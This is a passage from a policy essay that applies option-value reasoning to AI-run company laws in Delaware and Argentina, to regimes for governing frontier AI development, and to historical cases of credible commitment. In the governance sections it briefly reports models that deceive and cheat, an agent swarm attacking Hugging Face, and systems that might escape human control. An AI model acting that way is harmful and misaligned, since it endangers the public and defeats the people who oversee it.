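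The Delaware draft blocks Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC without a member dissolves, and one AIC can't be the member of another. However, an AIC could own an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC. If the second AIC owned the first in the same way, the draft's wording would not clearly prevent a ring of companies with no human owner. The committee could refuse to admit such a structure, but the draft lets owners transfer their interests later without expressly requiring the committee's approval.

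Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) treats Bayern's method as a warning. LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. He thinks governments would struggle to get rid of them, because states compete for registrations and a company can move to another state by filing papers. Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report this to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

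If LoPucki is right, the difficulty of reversing a legal form for AI-run companies depends on the most permissive jurisdiction, and Delaware's power to repeal its own law matters less than it appears. But competition between jurisdictions does not always prevent regulation. Bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, were once common and useful for hiding ownership. Nevada and Wyoming banned them in 2007 and Britain in 2015, and international pressure led many tax havens to restrict them. This took years of coordinated effort, so LoPucki's argument is better evidence that reversing the legal form would be difficult than that it would be impossible.

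If Delaware waits, people could still use Bayern's method to set up AI-run companies, but the companies would not have a recognised form. Such a form could attract banks and large customers, which would make AI-run companies both more useful and harder to abolish.

### Argentina's automated companies

President Milei has promoted Argentina's bill as a law for companies without people. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika* reports Milei's argument that legal personality would let the state tax, supervise and punish autonomous companies, and close them if they broke the law. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can frighten an AI system with prison.

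The bill is more cautious than its publicity. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* explains that a human administrator would have to oversee each "automated company", and that the company would be liable for damage its AI systems caused. Stanciuc's (2026) *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* reports that a human promoter would also have unlimited liability. These requirements partly answer Harari because they leave someone the law can punish.

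Delaware's draft rule would be temporary but would protect the owner. Argentina would put its rule into general company law but leave the promoter exposed to the losses. Argentina's version might therefore be harder to repeal but leave less harm uncompensated, at least if the promoter has enough money.

The plan was still a bill when *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) discussed it in October, so no repeal is needed yet. The president's office told reporters in July that no companies or investment commitments depended on it, though one lawyer had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs. If the bill passes and a later government abolishes automated companies, it might have to compensate their foreign owners, a cost that Delaware would not face from its own residents. Argentina has investment treaties with many countries, and investors brought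 dozens of claims against it over its emergency measures in the crisis of 2001 and 2002.

### Bans on AI personhood

Some states have instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, along with animals and features of the natural environment. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

These laws may not stop companies like Delaware's, because in an AIC the company owns the property and signs the contracts, and the AI system only manages the company. A ban on personhood for AI systems does not obviously prevent a company, which is already a legal person, from following a system's decisions. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further and forbid AI systems to serve as company managers. If an AIC from Delaware did business in a state with a ban, a court there might have to decide whether to respect its owner's limited liability.

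A ban may be harder to reverse than it looks. An ordinary majority can repeal it, and few businesses or jobs depend on it, but few people would gain enough from repeal to campaign for it, and Freitas-Groff's evidence suggests that laws nobody thinks about can survive for a very long time. A ban also leaves officials with no experience of supervising AI managers, so the state would start late if it later decided to allow them. The broad bans carry a further risk because they would also cover any future AI system that had interests of its own, and how the law should treat such a system is a separate question from who should manage a company.

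A narrow ban would be easier to revisit. It could forbid AI systems from managing companies without a responsible human, leave the moral and legal status of AI systems open, and expire after five years unless legislators renewed it.

### Ban, wait, pilot or permanent form

The earlier two-period example can be used to compare the four choices. There, the permanent form is worth 22, and a legislature that decides after the first period can expect 60 if it has learned the truth and 12 if it has learned nothing.

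Suppose waiting has a 25% chance of revealing the truth, perhaps through experience in Argentina or with ordinary LLCs. A pilot at a tenth of full scale yields 1 in the first period instead of 10, has a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and loses 5 in harm and winding up. A ban is like waiting, except that legislators have only a 50% chance of ever reconsidering it.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
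|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.5 × 24 | 12 |
| Wait | (0.25 × 60) + (0.75 × 12) | 24 |
| Pilot | 1 + (0.5 × 60) + (0.5 × 12) − 5 | 32 |
| Permanent form | 10 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) | 22 |

Because the inputs are invented, the thresholds where the ranking changes are more useful than the values. The pilot is better than waiting if the losses from harm and winding up total less than 13. If they total 5, the pilot is better as long as its chance of revealing the truth is above about 33%. Delaware's draft could have a lower chance than that, because its companies cannot deal with consumers, their owners may replace or retrain the agents during a test, and the final report may arrive too late.

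A pilot is also worth less if legislators will keep the form whatever they learn. In the example, waiting is better once the chance of this is above one in three. Delaware's interest in fees makes this a serious possibility. Callahan said the state was "designing the runway" for AI innovation, according to Delaware News (2025).

Waiting becomes more attractive if other places produce good evidence. Waiting would be better than the pilot if its chance of revealing the truth rose above about 42%. Argentina's law alone might not provide enough evidence, because observing companies with a human administrator would show little about companies without one.

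The ban comes last only because the example leaves out harm from AI-run companies that already operate under LLC law. The other three choices would let those companies keep operating. If a ban prevented harm worth more than 12, it would be better than waiting, and above 20 it would also be better than the pilot. A legislature that feared such harm could combine a pilot with a ban by admitting a few AICs to the pilot and temporarily forbidding AI-managed companies outside it. Delaware's draft, by contrast, still lets anyone who does not want supervision use an LLC.

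The permanent form is the best of the four options only if the state is unlikely to learn much from waiting or from a pilot. Even then, a full-scale law that the state could easily repeal would be better, and none of the supporters' arguments requires permanence.

So the test favours a pilot, but a better one than the June draft describes. Every AIC's charter could expire soon after its test. Tests could end by month 24, and an evaluator who doesn't answer to the Secretary of State could submit a final report by month 30. To be admitted, applicants could be required to shut down the agent in front of an inspector and run the business without it for a week. The bill could specify whether owners must cover losses above the company's capital, and require insurance if they don't have to. Delaware's general corporation law already preserves claims against companies if the legislature repeals it,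 and the AIC chapter could do the same for both repeal and expiry.

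## Choosing a governance regime for AI development

Delaware can admit a few AI-managed companies, watch what they do and end the trial. A national government can't run such a small trial of its rules for building the most advanced AI systems, because one dangerous system could affect everyone. Option-value reasoning is common in the debate about these rules, but people use it to support conflicting policies. Some want no new laws yet, some want governments to prepare to regulate, and others want to prohibit the most dangerous development.

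### One argument, opposite policies

Rinehart (2025) makes the case for holding back legislation in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Like Parisi and colleagues, Rinehart treats the freedom to postpone a rule as a real option. Rinehart thinks waiting is often better in a new market because it lets lawmakers see where the problems are, even though people usually want them to hurry when technology outruns the law. Existing law offers some protection in the meantime. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI, and agencies can order product recalls and enforce consumer protection law.

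This reasoning works best for harms that are frequent, visible and possible to compensate. A court can learn from one biased hiring system before dealing with the next. Rinehart also claims that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is harder to accept because detecting a danger helps only if people can still stop it.

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, share Rinehart's worry about premature rules. They argue that governments have a poor record of predicting technology and that regulatory regimes are often harder to change than people expect. But because governments need years to build the capacity to regulate well, Winter and Bullock recommend building it now while postponing heavy restrictions.

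Supporters of a ban regard AI development as the irreversible step. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Supporters see a ban as a way of waiting, because governments can lift it, whereas a system that escapes human control may be impossible to recall.

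| Policy | What is hardest to undo | Who learns, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Pass no new laws yet | A bad law | Regulators and courts, from problems that appear in use |
| Build capacity now | A bad law, or years without preparation | Public agencies, from developers' reports and their own tests |
| Prohibit superintelligence | A system that nobody can control | Researchers, from safety work before anyone builds it |

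In the two-period calculation, the permanent commitment can be either a law or a technology, and the expected losses determine which matters more. In the earlier example, the expected loss from enacting the permanent law was 48. If leaving development unregulated for the same period has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 10,000, and the law would prevent this, the expected loss from waiting is 100. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10. Two people who agree about how hard laws are to repeal could therefore recommend opposite policies because they estimate this chance differently.

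They may also disagree about how much researchers could learn during a strict ban. If researchers can find out how to control superintelligence only by studying systems close to it, the ban would delay the evidence that could justify lifting it.

### What Winter and Bullock would build

Winter and Bullock begin with two kinds of disclosure rules. Transparency rules require developers to publish material that anyone can check, while reporting rules require them to send more sensitive material to a government office. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish their safety policies. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule covering safety tests and the security of model weights, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock would restore federal reporting, then add independent auditors to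 check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

They would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. This gap in protection matters because a dangerous release may be legal. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released such a model without warning and without breaking any law. A bipartisan bill in Congress would protect people who report dangers of this kind.

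Governments need experts to use this information. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little. They want Congress to give the American centre a permanent legal basis and a larger budget, and suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the government could call on in an emergency. They also want better security at AI companies, because a government can no longer delay a dangerous model once a foreign power has stolen a copy.

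Rules should be easy to update. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to correct the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency supervised by elected politicians set such definitions.

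Their last proposal is to leave the states free to regulate for now. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules without adding any federal ones, and it would have been hard to undo because Congress passes few laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise recommends that a federal safety law override state laws only on the specific functions it covers. Rinehart distrusts hasty state laws and thinks speculative risks are a federal matter, but Congress can wait without forbidding the states to act, and a long ban on state laws is itself a commitment.

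### What preparation costs

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would barely affect innovation and that taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. The evidence supports them on reporting. They estimate that the abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

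Auditing is more expensive, as Winter and Bullock concede, and recent experience suggests that access is a large part of the cost. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. By December, the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them everything promised, according to thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The need to protect intellectual property made full access expensive and awkward.

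Rinehart points out that a regulator's freedom to act later leaves companies uncertain about what the rules will be. He thinks this uncertainty helps explain why large technology companies sometimes ask for federal regulation. An agency with broad powers in reserve could therefore discourage investment before using any. This matters little for a reporting rule, but it would matter more for a power to stop a company from training a model.

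Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on staying prepared. They say the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is justified. This is a good argument for a large budget, but it doesn't help a government choose between measures, because nearly all of them would meet this standard. Political capital is also scarce, and a Congress that enacts 27 bills in a year will not enact everything on their list.

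### Knowing when to act

Winter and Bullock's claim that prepared governments will act at the right time is weaker, because they themselves describe how experts misjudge exponential growth. In early 2020 epidemiologists dismissed Covid-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for more than a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off. Better information might not have prevented those mistakes, because the people who made them already had data.

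Bullock (2026) admits in a shorter article that he can't guarantee agreement on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. One reader replied that deciding when to use the option is the harder problem.

Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether governments will act on the dangers they notice. By late July the US government had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. It had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reports. Officials had noticed a danger and acted on it with existing powers. But after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown and Trump refused. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Trump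 and the company heads disagreed less about what the agents had done than about whether the danger mattered more than the race with China, and more reporting by developers would not settle that.

A prepared government may also act when it shouldn't. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who have the tools to intervene will start to see reasons to use them everywhere. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that an unprepared government is likely to regulate clumsily in a crisis.

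An invented example shows how much false alarms matter. Suppose AI development has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, in which case acting in time prevents a loss of 500. If it does not become dangerous, a false alarm leads to needless restrictions.

| | Unprepared government | Prepared government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting in time if AI is dangerous | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a false alarm if it is not | 10% | 20% |
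| Loss from a false alarm | 200 | 100 |
| Expected value of the government's actions | −8 | 7 |

Preparation is worth up to 15 here, even though it doubles the chance of a false alarm, because a competent government does less damage when it is wrong. But if the prepared government's chance of a false alarm were above about 37%, preparation would make matters worse even if it took no resources.

Who controls the agencies therefore matters as much as what they know. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. White House supervision offers little protection if the abuse comes from the White House. Winter and Bullock recognise this danger. They describe how the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies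 to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute, and for that reason they do not recommend broader emergency powers. Without them, however, a government that knew exactly what was wrong might still have to wait for Congress to pass a bill.

Rules that take effect automatically could narrow the gap. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest one for developers. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who also pause related work. They resume once they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Developers would therefore agree on when to pause before anyone knows whose model will fail. The scheme still depends on good tests and on companies keeping their word, and some companies have since dropped similar pledges of their own.

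### Buying the ability to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It says that society might need "the option to buy time", but that nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow all the leading developers together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to create those tools.

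The signatories asked for the option to slow AI development later, so someone can consistently support their request and oppose a slowdown today. The tools for a slowdown might include ways to detect large training runs, inspectors inside companies, and legal permission for competitors to agree on limits. Without these tools, a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. According to one comment on the statement's website, the effort must be international, and a bad implementation could make things worse.

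Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had previously supported more modest measures. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he wrote in June that developers had asked only for measures that preserved options, such as transparency laws, because policymakers could not yet see AI's larger effects. He thought the evidence had since become undeniable.

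In September he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested what more capable agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

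1. Companies give independent evaluators ongoing access, so that outsiders can verify any promise to slow down.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

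Amodei's reasoning about timing closely fits the option-value argument. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. If alignment research made no progress in that time, his case would be much weaker.

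A halt would need stricter verification than a slowdown, since a country that cheated could gain a large lead. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would cap the computing power used in training and have inspectors monitor large clusters of AI chips. Training the most advanced models takes huge data centres and chips from very few manufacturers, which gives inspectors something to look for. But better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, as DeepSeek demonstrated, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly dangerous models.

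An American slowdown could also slow Chinese developers, which weakens the usual objection that China would overtake the US if it slowed down alone. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the output of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

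These estimates concern policies that nobody has tried. If they are roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement. A year-long halt would be much riskier, because it would last nearly twice as long as the current lead.

### From a call for legislation to a six-week delay

Voluntary action came first. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out in September that the leading companies could have slowed down at any time, but that competition and the prospect of record share sales discouraged them from doing so. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January.

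The delay is at least six weeks, or 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he had asked for. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and related work, on top of the dozens of engineers who have already moved, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

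A six-week delay is easy to reverse and shows that a company can delay, but it is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its new shareholders may resist a delay that costs them much more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to pass a law that binds every company. It would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. The speed limits may be the most contentious of these. The newsletter Noahpinion calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate about pacing.

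Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined. His answer would show whether he objects mainly to authoritarian states getting ahead, which a treaty could prevent, or to losing the benefits, which would happen even with a treaty.

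International progress has been small. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China's leadership dismissed his September proposal as a "Cold War playbook", Alberto reports. Preserving the American lead makes a slowdown more acceptable to Washington but less acceptable to Beijing, and a verified halt would need Beijing's consent.

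### What it would take to undo each regime

Governments also have to decide who should build advanced AI, if anyone does. Each arrangement would make different things hard to undo.

| Regime | What becomes hard to undo | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Private developers under national law | Investors' property rights and political influence | Safety rules and permission to release products |
| A single national project | Concentrated control, and rival projects abroad | The government can redirect or close the project |
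| A joint international project | Treaty duties and knowledge that members have shared | Members can renegotiate the terms |
| A moratorium | Lost time, and any veto over lifting it | Development can resume |

Private companies now lead AI development. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep them in the lead but let people and governments around the world buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government could still set safety rules, block products and stop the development of more advanced models. It would give up much of its power to take over a company, for example by promising in a treaty not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys to the company's data centres, so that two-thirds of them could halt the machines if the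 United States, as host, broke its promises.

Bostrom's proposal deliberately makes the choice of private development hard to reverse so that rivals have less reason to race. Foreign governments that own part of the leading company can share its profits without building a competitor. But powerful investors would resist any later government that concluded private development had been a mistake. Bostrom counts their resistance as an advantage because it protects the company from seizure, but they could also resist costly safety rules. He intends the model for the period before superintelligence, but shares do not expire, so the owners' claims would outlast that period.

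A national project would have no outside shareholders to compensate, and a president could end it with an order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to start one, perhaps in 2027 or 2028, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Secrecy would make mistakes harder to notice. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. The project was fairly easy to end, and Congress transferred its work from the army to a civilian commission in 1946. But Congress kept a government monopoly that barred companies from owning reactors until a new law in 1954, and the weapons still exist.

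Bostrom also compares how widely each arrangement would spread influence, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American project that all Americans controlled equally, so influence would be extremely unequal under both. The comparison also treats shares as votes, although most people own too few shares to influence a company.

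Two past moratoria lasted for very different lengths of time. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met in Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider the ban by 1990. It is still in force, because ending it takes three-quarters of the votes and many members now oppose commercial whaling altogether.

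A ban on superintelligence could follow either path. The biologists wanted to resume their research and set a date to discuss how. The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep the ban until there is scientific consensus and strong public support, but it sets no date and doesn't name anyone to decide when those conditions are met. A determined minority of scientists might keep such a ban in place for decades. Supporters may welcome that, but then they can't also argue that a ban is easy to lift.

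### Intelsat's temporary terms

A joint project could be a laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre, which many countries fund and run together. Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep its work secret with staff from all over the world. Members who left could take their knowledge with them, and no later treaty could reverse that.

Intelsat, the satellite network whose interim agreements MacAskill admires, was closer to a business. The United States and its partners signed those agreements in 1964 to build the network. Votes depended on investment, and Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with 61% of them. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the terms kept Comsat's above half.

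Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each country's investment share followed its use of the network, and no country could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, however much it had invested. Every government also had one vote in a separate assembly. As other countries used the network more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. The United States had given up control peacefully, on terms it had helped to write.

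MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, his colleague at Forethought, treat Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. They argue that both the United States and its allies did better than they would have if the United States had acted alone, and that an "Intelsat for AGI" deserves consideration alongside models based on CERN or the Manhattan Project.

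The Intelsat analogy is weakest on the points that matter most for reversibility. A communications network is worth more to its leader when other countries join, so the United States had a reason to offer them better terms. The leader in advanced AI might need partners less each year. Intelsat's members also had nine years between the first agreements and the permanent ones. Satellites improved in that time but did not threaten to change who held power. An AI project would need to renegotiate much sooner, before one member became strong enough to ignore the others. Intelsat also did not prevent competition. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik, and that several countries launched their own satellite systems.

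### How the European Union revised its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how a government can revise an existing regime. The Act took effect in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin in stages over the following years. Officials can update its annexes and some procedures without a new law, but its core definitions are harder to change. One result, according to Winter and Bullock, is that it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies a model has created a new one, which would bring its own legal duties, because the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them.

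In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that became law in July 2026, six days before rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect. The Omnibus postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and similar rules for AI in regulated products until August 2028. It also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

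The European Union took more than three years to pass the Act but only about eight months to amend it. The timing helped, because few companies had finished reorganising their work around the high-risk rules, so postponing the rules wasted little investment. A change of the same size could be much harder in 2030.

The postponement could be a response to evidence or to pressure. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was true, and the Commission had not expected it when it set the dates. But more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a two-year delay in July 2025. Officials had learned about their own preparations, but not about whether the rules would reduce harm or what they would cost. Nobody can find that out until the rules apply, so the delay means waiting longer for this evidence.

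The new ban is a clearer case of learning. Around the start of 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people, and legislators added the ban within months. Rinehart would expect roughly this response to an observed harm, but the people in the images had already been harmed.

The high-risk dates will be a better test of the Commission's explanation for the delay. That explanation will have been correct if the standards are ready by December 2027 and the rules take effect. If the standards are ready and companies still win another postponement, lobbying will be the more likely reason.

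## When a permanent commitment is worth its price

The main objection to keeping institutions easy to change is that an arrangement cannot serve as a promise if its makers can revise it at will. The European Union, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk AI six days before they were due to apply. Companies that had ignored the deadline saved money, while those that had prepared for it spent some too early. Both now have less reason to believe the next date.

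The two-period calculation assigns no value to credibility, because nobody in it reacts to what the legislature might do later. Real lenders, investors and rival states try to predict whether the terms will change once they have committed themselves. If they expect a change, they ask for better terms or stay away. Precommitment means giving up later freedom of choice to gain something now, and the gain usually comes from parties like these.

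### Plans that stop being the best

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can lose by always doing what looks best at the time. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never build dams there, but people foresee that once houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build anyway. The government then ends up paying for dams to protect houses in the wrong place, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

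Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. It was the best plan when the government made it but later stops being the best, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* contrasts this with a "game against nature". The legislature's choice about a new legal form was a game against nature, because the form had a 60% chance of success whatever the legislature planned to do if it failed. On the flood plain, by contrast, how people expect the government to respond to a flood changes how many of them live there.

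A rule without exceptions would solve the problem, but it can be harsh. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of people who lose their homes to a river that seldom floods. A strict rule against bailouts would deny them help, even though they did nothing reckless.

The option-value argument assumes that people change a plan because they have learned something, but in the flood plain example the government changes its plan because other people have already acted on it. Outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies, since a government that breaks a promise can usually point to some new fact. Leaving a government free to respond to new information therefore also leaves it free to break its promises.

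The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain power by binding themselves. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim is willing to promise silence but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each has a secret the other could reveal. He also argued that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

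In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he tells his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster treated this as a rational response to a weakness that Ulysses could foresee. Many people have described constitutions in the same way, as limits that a society accepts in a calm moment to protect itself from later passions. The economist David Henderson similarly sees the US Constitution, with independent courts to enforce it, as a way of handling the problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

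By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster doubted that the Ulysses story fits constitutions. A society is not one person, and those who write a constitution mostly limit what other people can do. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also doubted that a constitution can bind a society as firmly as ropes bind a man, because nobody outside the society can enforce it. And framers often write constitutions during upheavals, when their own passions are strong. Ulysses's commitment was also temporary, since the crew untied him once the ship had passed the island.

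### What limits on the English Crown achieved

The best-known historical case for binding a government comes from seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

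North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) argues that such behaviour made it hard for the Crown to borrow, and that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved the problem. Parliament removed James II and gave the throne to William and Mary, with new limits on their powers. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented many of the lenders. A king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. From 1694 most loans went through the new Bank of England, which would have had to stop lending if the government stopped paying interest.

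Just before the revolution, the government owed about £1 million, or 2% to 3% of national output. Nine years later it owed nearly £17 million, or about 40%, and the money helped it fight France. Its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, carried 14% interest. New loans carried 6% to 8% by the end of that decade and 3% by the 1730s. On the 1730 debt of £51 million, the difference between 14% and 3% would have been about £5.7 million a year, slightly more than the government's total spending that year.

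Critics doubt that the new limits caused this. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688 and rose and fell with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker property rights. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. The historian Stephan Epstein noted that in the early 1690s the French king, who had no parliament to restrain him, could borrow at 5% while the English Crown paid 10%.

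Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Lenders who distrust a king mostly limit how much they lend him, since a higher rate would only give him more reason to default. The amount lent did rise abruptly. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £4.1 million by 1705 and £29.6 million by 1715.

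Cox also thinks that North and Weingast chose the wrong reforms. In his account, the most important change was that Parliament stopped granting kings most of their taxes for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then for another six, and then for one, four and five years. Cox measures how much this threatened a king with the formula

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

Here T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end in n years, P is the king's permanent revenue, and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. For James II the result is about 7%, and for William and Mary it is about 69%. Parliament could soon punish a king who misspent its money, so it was willing to give him more. Tax receipts had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700.

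If Cox is right, the standard example of credible commitment relied on sunset clauses. Even on North and Weingast's account, the settlement was far from permanent, because the Crown and Parliament together could still change almost anything. Lenders gained because the monarch, who had the strongest reason to break a promise, could no longer do so alone.

### How much permanence has to add

In the legislature's example, the permanent form was worth 22 and the repealable one 70 − 0.4c, where c is the reversal cost. The permanent form is better only if permanence itself adds more than

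48 − 0.4c

If c is 10, permanence has to add more than 44, twice the permanent form's original value, to make that form better than a repealable version. Even if the legislature could not pass a repealable version, permanence would have to add more than 38 to make the permanent form better than waiting, which was worth 60.

Suppose the extra benefit arrives only if the form succeeds, for example because investors put more money into companies they expect to last. The gain from success would then have to rise from 100 to more than 173 for the permanent version to be the better choice. Bernanke's bad news principle does not rule out this argument, because the extra gain would go only to the permanent version and so would not cancel out of the comparison.

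Investors can often trust a repealable law as much as a permanent one. Suppose that once companies have invested, a later legislature could gain 30 by changing the terms of a successful form in its own favour. Investors who foresee this will stay away. If any change costs the legislature 31, it has no reason to change the successful form, but it would still repeal a failed one to avoid losing 120. The repealable form is then worth 57.6 plus whatever the investors' trust adds, while the permanent form is worth 22 plus the same amount. The permanent form is therefore worse, however valuable that trust is.

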